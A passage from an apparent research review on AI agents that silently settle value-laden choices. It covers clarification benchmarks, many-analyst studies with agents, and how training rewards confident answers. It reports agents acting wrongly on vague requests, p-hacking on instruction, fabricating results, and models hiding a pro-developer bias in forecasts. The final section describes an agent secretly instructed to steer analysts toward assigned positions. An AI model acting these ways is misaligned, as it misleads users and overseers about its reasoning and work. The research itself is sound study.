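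The clarifying questions are better evidence. Agents asked them in almost a third of runs when the goal was missing and in about a twentieth when the constraints were missing. A request without a goal doesn't specify what to produce, but one without a constraint still looks complete, so the agent carries on. To estimate what would have happened if users had answered every question the agents asked, Huang and colleagues substituted results from the fully specified requests. In this estimate, the share of runs that finished the task and kept to the constraints rose by 24.1 percentage points for missing goals and by 3.2 for missing constraints.

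Of the five models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna did best when the request was complete, but came fourth and fifth on average when something was unclear or missing. How often agents asked questions also depended on the harness. They asked in 26.6% of the poorer runs with one harness, and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three.

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied requests in a way that comes closer to inductive risk. They wrote 32 versions of each of 69 kinds of software operations task, such as deleting old branches of a codebase or silencing an alert. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the intended action, how precisely they identified its target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread through a shared system, but the correct action for each task stayed the same. Five combinations of model and harness, using Claude Haiku 4.5,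 Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4, attempted all 2,208 requests without a human approving each step.

When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of cases, depending on the combination. The paper's abstract gives these figures as shares of all runs, but they apply only to runs in which the agent acted. As a share of all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%. An unclear target reduced accuracy the most. In runs where the agents acted, they did exactly what the user wanted 67.9% of the time when the request named a unique target and 8.6% of the time when the reference was vaguest.

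The agents acted almost as often when a mistake would spread (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). Under the threshold formula, an agent should need more certainty before acting when a mistake would be worse. The test used only two levels of stakes, so a starker contrast might have had more effect, but none of the five combinations showed much effect.

Ji and colleagues suggest that agents ask questions when they can see that a particular fact is missing. An agent told to delete "the old branch" can see several old branches and ask which one the user means, but when an action is merely dangerous, no particular fact is missing. Agents asked more often as the target became less clear, but the rate did not rise steadily as intentions became vaguer, or rise much as the stakes increased. The share of runs in which agents asked ranged from 1.7% with DeepSeek-v4 to 44.5% with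 Claude Haiku 4.5 in Anthropic's own harness.

If this explanation is right, agents are likely to overlook silent defaults. When a library has already set a threshold to 0.5, nothing is visibly missing. An agent could become very good at asking which branch to delete and still never ask how many wrongful refusals are acceptable to avoid one missed danger. This extrapolates from tests of missing facts and permissions on fairly weak models, and nobody has yet shown that the same pattern holds for values.

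Some unstated requirements involve people other than the user. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested 16 models on 205 scenarios in which a seemingly simple request carried unstated requirements, such as respecting a person's privacy or accessibility needs. An agent could discover each requirement by exploring its simulated environment. The best model succeeded in 48.3% of the scenarios. That figure also covers other kinds of requirements, including avoiding catastrophic risks, so it does not show how often agents overlooked somebody's interests.

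*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested three research agents, which search for sources and write a report, on questions that lacked necessary detail. These agents, too, usually gave no sign that information was missing, and they could return a well-cited answer to a broader or different question than the user intended. Good citations probably make this harder to notice, because checking the sources would not reveal it.

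### Recognising a question of value

A model has to recognise that a choice is value-laden before it can tell the user so. Researchers call a related ability moral sensitivity, which means picking out the morally relevant features of a situation. An agent in the middle of writing a classifier has to find those features itself. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) points out that the usual tests hardly measure this ability, because they present ready-made dilemmas with the relevant features already highlighted.

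*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tried to correct for this by adding morally irrelevant details to 1,000 cases from four areas of social life. Models identified substantially the same moral features with and without the added details. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that irrelevant detail alone does not stop a model from identifying what matters. But looking for moral features in a story is much easier than noticing, unprompted, that a loss weighting favours somebody.

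A direct test would give a model a finished analysis and ask it to separate the choices that depend on values from the ones that don't. The 0.5 threshold and the proxy label would belong in the first group, and the format of an ID number in the second. No such test seems to have been published. The test would need a fair scoring method, because philosophers disagree about some cases. Researchers could ask people with different priorities what they would have chosen, and count a choice as value-laden if those people still disagree once they have the same facts.

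A model could score well on that test and still not speak up during its work. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) cites Su and Cardie's finding that models often flag an ambiguity when asked about it but still answer the ambiguous question directly. It also cites a finding by Tang and colleagues that agents often went ahead after naming a risk. Both findings resemble the mismatch between explanation and code in Zhang and Coston's experiment.

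A model may also be unable or unwilling to report that its own values affected an answer. *Value Leakage* (2026) tested this with questions that are hard to check, such as the probability that the AI bubble will pop within five years. When the user mentioned a possible investment, Claude models gave a lower probability if the investment was in Anthropic, their developer, than if it was in OpenAI. Several leading models were influenced in similar ways without acknowledging it in the answer or in the written reasoning before it. A forecast differs from an unspecified threshold because the user wants an unbiased estimate and has no choice to make. But if an agent estimates probabilities and then applies a threshold to them, its values can also affect the estimates, and disclosing the threshold would not reveal that.

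## Studies that run the same analysis many times with AI agents

The experiments in the last section tested choices that the researchers had picked in advance. Many-analyst studies can also find choices that nobody thought to test. In these studies, researchers give the same data and question to many analysts who work separately. They record each analysis path, which is the full sequence of choices from the dataset to a reported conclusion, then examine how much the conclusions differ and which choices account for the differences. Such studies used to be rare because they needed dozens of teams and months or years of coordination. An AI agent can finish an analysis in about 15 minutes for a dollar or two, so researchers can now run thousands of analyses.

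### What 73 human teams did with one dataset

Several of the agent studies use the same human baseline, *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022). In that study, 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. All the teams received the same immigration figures for 31 countries and the same international survey on government's role in areas such as pensions, health care and jobs. Each team had to decide which survey questions, countries and years to use, which statistical model to fit, and whether to measure immigration by the immigrant share of the population (the stock) or the change in that share (the flow).

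The teams produced 1,253 estimates. About a quarter were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, 16.9% were significantly positive, and the rest were not significantly different from zero. Some teams drew separate conclusions for stock and flow, which made 89 conclusions. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and called it untestable with these data in 12.

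Breznau and colleagues recorded 107 choices that at least three teams had made, but these choices explained only 2.6% of the variation in the estimates. The teams' expertise and prior beliefs explained even less. Much of the remaining variation may come from what Breznau and colleagues describe as decisions "so minute that they often do not even register as decisions". People, too, evidently accept technical defaults without noticing.

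The results differ partly because the teams were given a loose question. *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* (Engzell, 2023) objects that the teams tested several hypotheses, since the survey questions range from pensions to housing. *Reply to Engzell* (Breznau and Rinke, 2023) answers that the study was meant to imitate a common situation in social science, where researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. People who ask an agent for an analysis are often in that situation, so the loose question makes the study more relevant to defaults that agents choose without saying so, even if it exaggerates how much careful analysts disagree.

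Immigration may also be an unusually bad case. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) reports 504 reanalyses of claims from 100 published studies. Analysts reached the original conclusion in 74% of the reanalyses and the opposite conclusion in only 2%. Effect sizes were less stable, with 34% of the new estimates close to the original. The analysts had the published papers, which may have pulled their choices towards the original ones.

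### Agents with a persona

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, replaced the human teams with agents built on two Claude models and two Qwen models. The agents worked on three questions, such as whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Each request specified the quantity to estimate, so the agents could not disagree by answering different questions. It also gave the agent one of five personas: an analyst who considered the hypothesis implausible, one who was neutral, one who considered it plausible, and two who looked for supporting results. The more extreme of the last two encouraged p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one gives the desired result.

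A separate model reviewed the full record of each of the 4,946 runs and passed 3,303 (67%). It rejected runs for problems such as made-up results or an estimate of the wrong quantity. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the p-hacking persona than with the sceptical one, depending on the dataset. This gap shrank but remained after screening, which rejected 57% of the p-hacking runs. Agents with the same persona also reached different conclusions depending on the model, especially on two of the three datasets. Telling an agent that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible had only a modest effect.

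Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that a stated belief could have a much larger effect. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents opposing beliefs on four questions, including the one about immigration, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report.

On immigration, the average estimates from agents with pro- and anti-immigration personas differed by 0.020. Among 42 human teams with a known stance, the gap was 0.028. This means that for each one-point rise in the immigrant share, the two sides' estimates of the change in support for welfare differed by 2.8 percentage points. The gap between the agents was 72% as large as the gap between the human teams.

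The gap between the anti-immigration and pro-immigration agents was close to zero in the first round and grew as they reacted to their own results. One anti-immigration agent took a negative estimate as evidence for its view. A pro-immigration agent that saw nearly the same estimate attributed it to differences between countries and decided to adjust for them. The agents then widened the gap by choosing to report a result that suited their views. Even when Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures, which removed any real link to welfare attitudes, a gap of 0.008 remained.

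An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reports across the four questions. Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics read summaries of 40 reports, and a majority found no major error in 31 of them. The human reviewers agreed only modestly, so some experts might have rejected an analysis that passed.

The 72% figure is less well supported than the finding that the agents' estimates differed. The human gap comes from data that Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, used to argue that researchers' views on immigration affected their results. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, traced that result to a coding error that had in effect dropped 80 data points from four teams that contradicted it. After they corrected the error, the effect of ideology was no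 longer statistically significant. The 72% figure means little if the human gap is smaller than 0.028 or is mostly noise.

### The m-value

Someone who reads only one of these reports cannot tell whether other reasonable analyses would agree with it. Miao and colleagues propose measuring this with the m-value, the probability that an analysis path without major errors, drawn from those an analyst might plausibly choose, gives a result at least as extreme as the reported one. The m-value concerns how the result would vary across analyses of the same data, whereas a p-value concerns how it would vary with new data under the same analysis. The m-value is twice the smaller of two shares, the share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one and the share with a result at or above it.

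Suppose agents produce 200 acceptable analyses of a question, and a published report estimates an effect of +0.04. If three of the 200 give +0.04 or more, the smaller share is 1.5%, and doubling it gives an m-value of 0.03. The reported estimate is then an outlier, even if its p-value is 0.001. If 70 of the 200 give +0.04 or more, the m-value is 0.7 and the estimate is ordinary.

Miao and colleagues compared 897 human estimates from the immigration study with 4,392 agent analyses. If the human estimates had been random draws from the agents' analyses, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05. The actual share was 13.5%, and 40% among the statistically significant human estimates. Miao and colleagues see this as a sign of selective reporting. But Breznau and colleagues had guaranteed co-authorship to every team that finished, whatever it found, which removed the usual reason to report selectively.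 A simpler explanation for part of the excess is that people used methods the agents rarely tried. About a fifth of the human estimates came from a type of statistical model that the agents never used.

### A belief compared with an instruction

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the immigration task to two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and ran each agent 20 times under each of three conditions. In the first, they gave the agent only the task. In the second, they told the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. In the third, they told it to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best matched the hypothesis.

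The stated belief changed the agents' methods. Claude Code, for instance, included more countries, while Codex added more controls for differences between countries and years. Each agent's average estimate barely changed, going from −0.008 to −0.007. The number of runs that supported the hypothesis rose from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex. These increases could easily be due to chance.

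When told to find support, Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, though its estimates again changed little. Codex did so in five. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's reversal mainly to missing decision rules, since 12 of its 20 plans did not specify what would count as support, compared with nine when the prompt had no added instruction. That cannot be the whole explanation, because by their figures at least six of the eight runs with a rule also reported support, while none of the 11 runs with a rule did so without the instruction.

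A belief shifted the estimates in Miao and colleagues' experiment but not in Alizadeh and colleagues'. One reason may be that Miao and colleagues compared two opposite beliefs, while Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with none. The difference in which estimates they counted probably matters more. Miao and colleagues used the single estimate that each agent chose to report after seeing 100, while Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates in a run, which would hide a biased choice among them. Both experiments suggest that much of the steering happens when the agent decides what to report.

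### Where agents make the same choice

In finance, agents have made much more uniform choices than people. In *AI "Errors"*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) repeated a study in which 164 human teams tested six hypotheses about trading in European stock-index futures. They gave GPT-5.2 the human teams' instructions and ran it 158 times. The table shows some of the choices for one hypothesis, that market efficiency had not changed over time.

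| Choice | Human teams | GPT-5.2 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the change by fitting a trend line | 36% | 100% |
| Estimate it by averaging relative changes | 58% | 0% |
| Remove or limit outliers | 34% | 0% |
| Leave out the opening or closing period | 24% | 0% |
| Use daily values | 32% | 1% |
| Measure efficiency with a variance ratio | 63% | 71% |

Three other OpenAI models made similar choices. Part of the difference may come from the set-up. The data were confidential, so the model wrote its code from a description and never saw the trades. An analyst who cannot look at the data has less reason to remove odd values.

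The agents split more evenly than the human teams on how to measure clients' share of trading, with 51% counting euros and 49% counting contracts. In another case, clustering helped the agents avoid a mistake. They all fitted a trend line, whereas some human teams averaged daily relative changes and compounded them over a year, which biases the estimate downwards.

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, ran a similar experiment in which 150 Claude Code agents analyzed ten years of trades in an American stock fund. Here too, all the agents fitted a trend line, though the wording of the instructions may have encouraged it. On other choices, the agents split largely by model. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet 4.6 agents used autocorrelation, while all 50 Opus 4.6 agents used variance ratios. Both methods check whether past price changes help predict later ones.

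The choice of how to measure trading volume could reverse the answer. Agents that used dollars typically found annual growth of 6.1%, while agents that counted shares typically found an annual decline of 4.6%. When the agents revised their work after reading AI reviews, the spread of estimates hardly changed. When they saw the five top-rated reports, many switched methods, apparently by imitation. Of the agents that had used dollars, 87% switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

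### Why some studies find variety and others uniformity

| Study | Models | Analyses in each run | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertran and colleagues | Four, with five personas | One main estimate | Varied |
| Miao and colleagues | Mainly Sonnet 4.6, with opposing personas | 100, as instructed | Varied |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | Opus 4.7 (Claude Code) and GPT-5.5 (Codex) | 53 and 18 on average | Varied, but less so for Codex |
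| Huang and colleagues | Mainly GPT-5.2 | One estimate per hypothesis | Mostly clustered |
| Gao and Xiao | Mainly Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | One estimate per hypothesis | Varied between models, often clustered within one |

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Miao and colleagues built in some of the variety by telling their agents to vary seven kinds of choice. In the study by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code fitted an average of 53 statistical models per run, so it tried many options before reaching a conclusion. An agent that reports one estimate has to choose one option, so its habits matter more. Most people who ask for an analysis or a classifier want one result, so the finance studies are probably closer to everyday use in this respect.

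The tasks also differ in how many options they offer. The immigration question involves six survey questions, several measures of immigration and dozens of countries. Clients' share of trading can be read almost directly from the data. The middle half of GPT-5.2's estimates of how that share changed spanned only 0.1 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for the human teams. But the split between dollars and shares shows that results can vary widely even with few options.

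Mixing models adds variety that users of any one model never see. Gao and Xiao's agents, taken together, disagree about how to measure market efficiency, but someone who ran only Opus 4.6, even 50 times, would not find that disagreement.

### Many users with one default

Suppose ten people separately commission an analysis of market efficiency. If each hired a human team with the 36% chance of fitting a trend line seen in the finance study, the chance that all ten teams would fit one is about 1 in 27,000 (0.36^10). If they all used GPT-5.2, all ten analyses would very probably fit one. A reader might take ten matching reports as strong confirmation, although they would all depend on the same unexamined choice.

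Asking a second model helps a user notice a choice only when the two models tend to choose differently. In a check by Gao and Xiao, 34 of 35 Codex agents measured volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents, so a user who tried both would have a good chance of discovering that choice. They would probably not discover the choice of a trend line, because every GPT-5.2 run and every Claude agent made it.

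The m-value has the same weakness, because it depends on which analyses go into the comparison. If the other 90 Claude agents all counted dollars, a report that volume grew by 6.1% a year would have an m-value of about 0.6 among the Claude agents. Among the Codex agents it would be close to 0, and the report would look suspicious only because it departed from their shared default. The problem seems smaller for the immigration question. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt their comparison set with Codex, the m-values for 93% of the human estimates fell on the same side of 0.05 in both sets.

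### Open choices and value-laden ones

Disagreement among analysts is good evidence that a choice was open, but the choice may not be value-laden. For example, dollars and shares measure different things, and a user who knows which one matters can say so. None of the five agent studies asked agents to set a threshold or to weigh one kind of error against another.

The choice of countries in the immigration study is closer to a value judgment. Eastern Europe was included in 10% of Claude Code's runs and 5% of Codex's, compared with 25% of the human teams that Alizadeh and colleagues sampled. Leaving the region out means that a conclusion about what "the public" thinks is based on fewer people's views. An analyst could still defend the narrower sample on technical grounds, because similar countries are easier to compare.

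These studies also do not show that the agents made their choices without disclosing them. Claude Code usually put stock and flow into the same statistical model, which none of the sampled human teams did in their main analyses, but its written plans gave a reason for doing so, and a user who read the plan would have known. The studies mostly compared code, estimates and conclusions, and did not count how often an agent told its reader that another reasonable choice would have changed the answer.

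## Studies of how training rewards a confident answer over a question

An agent that doesn't mention the choices it makes may have learned this in training. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Developers then fine-tune it on example conversations that show how an assistant should behave. Preference training usually follows, and much of the research on why models rarely ask questions concerns this stage.

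### How comparisons become habits

In preference training, raters, who can be people or another AI model, compare answers, and developers fit a reward model to those comparisons. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) makes high-scoring answers more likely. A newer method, DPO (direct preference optimisation), skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

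This process can turn a mild preference into a near certainty. Suppose raters choose a direct answer over a clarifying question in 70% of comparisons. The best-fitting reward model then scores the direct answer higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A penalty of strength β keeps the language model close to its starting point. In theory, full training multiplies the model's original odds of answering directly by e^(0.85/β). With β at 0.1, a common setting for DPO, that factor is about 4,800, so a model that used to ask half the time would ask about once in 4,800 such requests. Real training usually stops well short of this, but it shifts the model in the same direction. As with the Borda count, this can happen without any developer choosing it.

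### When asking pays, and when it gets a good rating

Suppose an agent's technical default suits the user with probability *q*. A suitable result is worth 1 to the user and an unsuitable one 0. Asking always leads to a suitable result but lowers its value by *c* because it takes the user's time and annoys them. Proceeding is worth *q* on average and asking is worth 1 − *c*, so the agent should ask when *q* is below 1 − *c*. If *c* is 0.1, the agent should ask whenever the default has less than a 90% chance of suiting the user.

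But a model learns from ratings, which may differ from what the user gets. If raters give a question an average score of *r*, the model learns to ask only when the expected rating of proceeding is below *r*. That rating depends on what raters can see. Let *d* be the probability that a rater notices an unsuitable default and gives it 0. Raters who notice nothing wrong give 1. Proceeding then earns 1 − *d*(1 − *q*) on average, which is below *r* only when

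*q* < 1 − (1 − *r*)/*d*.

The table shows how unlikely the default has to be to suit the user before the model learns to ask.

| Unsuitable defaults that raters notice | Raters give a question 0.9 | Raters give a question 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| All | below 90% | below 60% |
| Half | below 80% | below 20% |
| One in five | below 50% | never asks |
| One in ten | never asks | never asks |

Suppose that a threshold of 0.5 suits 60% of the companies that order the filter for dangerous requests, and that asking a question lowers the score by 0.1. If raters noticed every wrong threshold, asking would score 0.9 and proceeding would average 0.6. But a rater who sees working code and a truthful report of 98.8% accuracy will seldom notice that the threshold is wrong for this company. If raters notice one time in ten, proceeding averages 0.96, so the model learns to proceed, even though these raters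 value a question exactly as much as the user does.

### Raters who see only the next reply

Raters may also undervalue questions. They usually compare only the model's next reply, so a direct answer looks more complete than a clarifying question. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected that this is why models tend to guess what the user means.

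They tried basing the labels on one further exchange, using questions that people had typed into Google. Many of these have several correct answers, depending on what the person meant. When a model proposed a clarifying question, simulated users with different answers in mind replied, and the model then answered each of them. The researchers ranked the clarifying questions by how many users got the answer they wanted. They compared these rankings with those from an existing reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn comparisons. The table gives F1 scores, which measure how well the final answers matched the expected ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

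| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, no preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, single-turn rankings | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, two-turn rankings | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The single-turn rankings helped Llama 2 but made little difference to the other two models, so such rankings seem to be poor at picking out useful questions. The experiment did not test the conjecture that raters mark questions down for looking unfinished. Learning when to ask was harder than learning what to ask. When Zhang and colleagues let the Llama 2 model decide whether to ask, its decisions matched human judgments of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random decisions.

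In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) examined UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers rated by an AI model. They found that 13.77% of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.35% of the rejected ones. The count includes every kind of question, even polite offers of further help, and it cannot show that the questions caused the lower ratings.

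They also trained Mistral 7B on this dataset and saved ten versions during training. Each version played the helper in conversations about emotional problems, and its turns were compared with the human helper's. As preference training went on, the timing of the model's clarifying questions matched the human helpers' less closely (a correlation of −0.78). The model did not ask less often, however. Clarifying questions made up 0.47% of its turns before preference training and 0.93% afterwards, a difference within the margin of error, compared with 3.05% for people. Preference training seems to have worsened the timing of the model's questions, but most of the shortage existed beforehand. In a separate set of Llama models trained on human ratings, the rate of questions and acknowledgements did fall, by 7.0% with PPO and 12.1% with DPO.

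These models are now old, and researchers have since published several methods for training models to ask clarifying questions. But *Let Me Clarify* (2026) describes clarifying behaviour as still "scarce in practice".

Two-turn labels bring *r* closer to a question's true value, but they do little to raise *d*. The simulated users knew the answer they wanted, so they would always notice a wrong one. But a company that orders a filter and gets one with a threshold of 0.5 cannot tell from the next two replies that the filter misses 90 of 160 dangerous requests. Raters would have to see those misses before they could prefer a model that had asked about them.

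### Raters who dislike doubt

An agent can use a threshold of 0.5 without stopping to ask, and add that this treats both errors as equally bad. The remark takes the user a few seconds to read, but raters might mark the answer down if they see the remark as hesitation.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested how a public reward model scores doubt about facts. They gave it questions about capital cities and the opening words of a reply. On average, plain openings such as "It's" scored 4.03, confident ones such as "I'm certain it's" scored 0.82, and hesitant ones such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's" scored −1.86. The human comparisons the model learned from showed a similar bias against doubt. Raters chose hesitant texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones, and they slightly preferred plain texts to emphatic ones.

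A silent default is a plain statement, the style that got the highest scores. People also seem to trust this style. In Zhou and colleagues' trivia game, participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones.

However, reward models can favour confidence when it is stated as a number. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, gave reward models two copies of the same answer, one with a stated confidence of 7 to 10 out of 10 and the other with 0 to 3. The reward models consistently scored the confident copy higher, even when raters had originally rejected the answer.

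It is less clear how much this affects the trained model. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO training widens the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. But in their results for Llama 3 8B, the gap shrank in nine of twelve comparisons, partly because the model got more answers right. For Mistral 7B, it mostly grew by small amounts. They also retrained the reward model to score high confidence well only on answers that raters had preferred. On common-sense questions, this cut Llama's gap from 17 to 12 percentage points with almost no change in accuracy.

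Neither study tested remarks about values, such as "this treats both errors as equally bad." That remark expresses no doubt, unlike "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott," which expresses doubt about a fact, and raters might even welcome it. Better calibration would not produce such remarks, because an agent can be rightly certain of its 98.8% figure, and so perfectly calibrated, without mentioning the threshold.

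### Tests with one right answer

Developers also choose between models and training methods by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark each response right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A clarifying question gets no credit under such marking either. If a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both score 0, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score. In the formula above, *r* is then 0, so the model should never ask.

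One of the nine is SWE-bench, which gives a coding model a real software problem and checks whether its fix passes a set of tests. A model that replies with a question has not written a fix, so it fails.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each test state a confidence target *t* and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a target of 90%, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9. If a model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is *p* − 9(1 − *p*), which is above 0 only if *p* is above 0.9. This is the threshold formula again, with a wrong answer nine times as bad as withholding a right one. Ordinary marking gives a wrong answer no lower a score than silence, so the benchmarks also contain a value-laden default. Kalai and colleagues would ideally set the penalty according to real harm, but consider this impractical because harm depends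 on the application and the users.

This incentive has probably grown stronger since 2024, because developers now also train models on such tasks. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, describes a method that replaces human comparisons with rewards a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests or a mathematical answer matches the solution. According to *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), refusal rates often collapse after this training, and models give assertive answers to questions they used to decline. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) tries to predict when such training teaches a model to bluff.

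Developers can also reward responses other than a direct answer. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains models not to guess when a query is unanswerable, and then to ask for the missing information or identify it. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) ranks asking a question highest, followed by giving an answer that states what it depends on, then admitting that no useful answer is possible. It also penalises unsupported assumptions.

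The conditional answer would suit many value-laden choices. An agent could deliver the filter with a threshold of 0.5 and add that 0.05 would be better if a miss is more than 11.5 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. But training a model to answer this way requires knowing which requests leave something out. Researchers can delete a premise from a mathematical problem and be sure that nobody can solve it. But a filter with a threshold of 0.5 runs without error, and an automatic test will not detect that the threshold is wrong for the people it affects. Kalai and colleagues note that their theory does not cover requests that depend on something the user left unsaid, such as a question about phones from someone who meant landlines.

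### Users who want the model to decide

Users also give ratings, by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used these ratings to study whether people like it when a model decides for them. They looked for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, pass moral judgments on the user's behalf or take over decisions that depend on the user's values. In an example of the last type, a user asks Claude to word message after message to a romantic partner and sends each one unchanged. Severe cases of each type made up fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025.

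The ratings come from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three types, conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share was substantially below average when users showed signs of having acted on Claude's decisions or moral judgments and regretted it. This fits the idea that ratings stay high until people see a consequence. However, users who rate conversations may not be typical, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that handed the decision back to them.

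High ratings from users do not necessarily make a model more willing to decide for them. Sharma and colleagues used 360 artificial prompts that invited Claude to overstep, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each, and picked the replies that a standard reward model scored highest. Choosing from a larger number of replies barely changed the share that took over the user's judgment, so the reward model neither favored nor penalized such replies much.

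The study offers only indirect evidence about silent defaults, because these users mostly knew they were handing over a decision and asked Claude to make it. Software development had one of the lowest rates of risk, under 1%, but this is not very reassuring, because the researchers' first filter removed purely technical uses of Claude and their rating guide classed help with technical tasks as harmless. If Claude had set a threshold of 0.5 without comment, the researchers would probably have missed it.

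### Explanations other than ratings

None of these studies tested whether training makes a model more likely to settle a value-laden choice without saying so. They measured failure to ask questions, reluctance to express doubt, guessing and user approval, so the link to silent defaults is an inference. It is reasonable because the incentives all favour a confident answer, but at least three other causes would produce much the same behaviour.

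The simplest explanation is imitation. Most published code calls the standard prediction function without discussing the threshold, and a model that copied it would use 0.5 without mentioning it. Mistral asked few clarifying questions before preference training, which fits this explanation. Shaikh and colleagues had first fine-tuned it on example conversations, and the assistant asked a question of any kind in only 11.83% of those conversations. Imitation does not explain everything, though. Zhou and colleagues found that the versions in the GPT-3 family without preference training expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the version with it expressed certainty more often.

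Agents may also be following instructions to finish the job without interrupting anyone. In AM-Bench, how often the same models asked questions depended heavily on the harness, although harnesses differ in more than their instructions. Shaikh and colleagues tested the effect of an instruction directly by telling GPT-3.5 to ask questions where appropriate. Follow-up questions rose from 10.8% of its turns to 42.3%, well above the human helpers' 27.9%, but the timing of its questions still matched theirs poorly. It is much easier to instruct a model to ask more often than to get it to ask at the right moments.

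The third possibility is that the model does not recognise that there is a choice. When Zhang and Coston described the setting of a prediction task, newer models wrote suitable code almost every time, which suggests that they had the skill but often failed to apply it unprompted. But even without that description, GPT-6 Astra usually mentioned the problem in the child-welfare task and never fixed it, so failing to notice cannot be the full explanation. The result also shows that current training does not always lead models to leave such problems unmentioned.

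Ratings may matter less than they did when most of these experiments took place. Sharma and colleagues point out that developers now often train models on synthetic data based on written rules, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, though human feedback is still central.

Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of one model on the same coding tasks with the same instructions. Raters of the first copy would see each finished program and its accuracy. Raters of the second would also see which harmless requests the program refused and which dangerous ones it missed. If the second copy then mentioned thresholds more often in new tasks, what raters can see would be part of the reason models leave them unmentioned.

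## Trials of whether people notice and resist an agent's choices

A silent default does little harm if the user notices and changes it. The closest evidence on whether users would do so comes from *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial that Anthropic published in October 2026 and that Zhang and Coston cite. Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin gave professional analysts an agent that secretly favoured one side of each decision, and counted how often the analysts ended up on that side. The agent argued openly for its side, so the trial tests resistance to an agent's advice more directly than it tests silent defaults.

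### Five decisions about a farm programme

The 50 analysts practised causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what an intervention changed. They spent about an hour using Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, to estimate how much an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative had helped and to recommend whether to expand or discontinue it.

Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* that hidden instructions gave the agent a randomly chosen side on each decision and told it to argue for that side. The agent had to be honest, not alter the data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Four of the five decisions concerned method, and the fifth was the recommendation. The table combines the options Turner (2026) lists for the four method decisions in *AI advice and expert judgment* with the rates given by the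 news site Obozrevatel.

| Decision | Options | Analysts who followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | Each farm equally, or by production | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Levels adjustment, or difference-in-differences | 82% |
| Which farms to assess | The full membership, or enrolled farms only | 81% |

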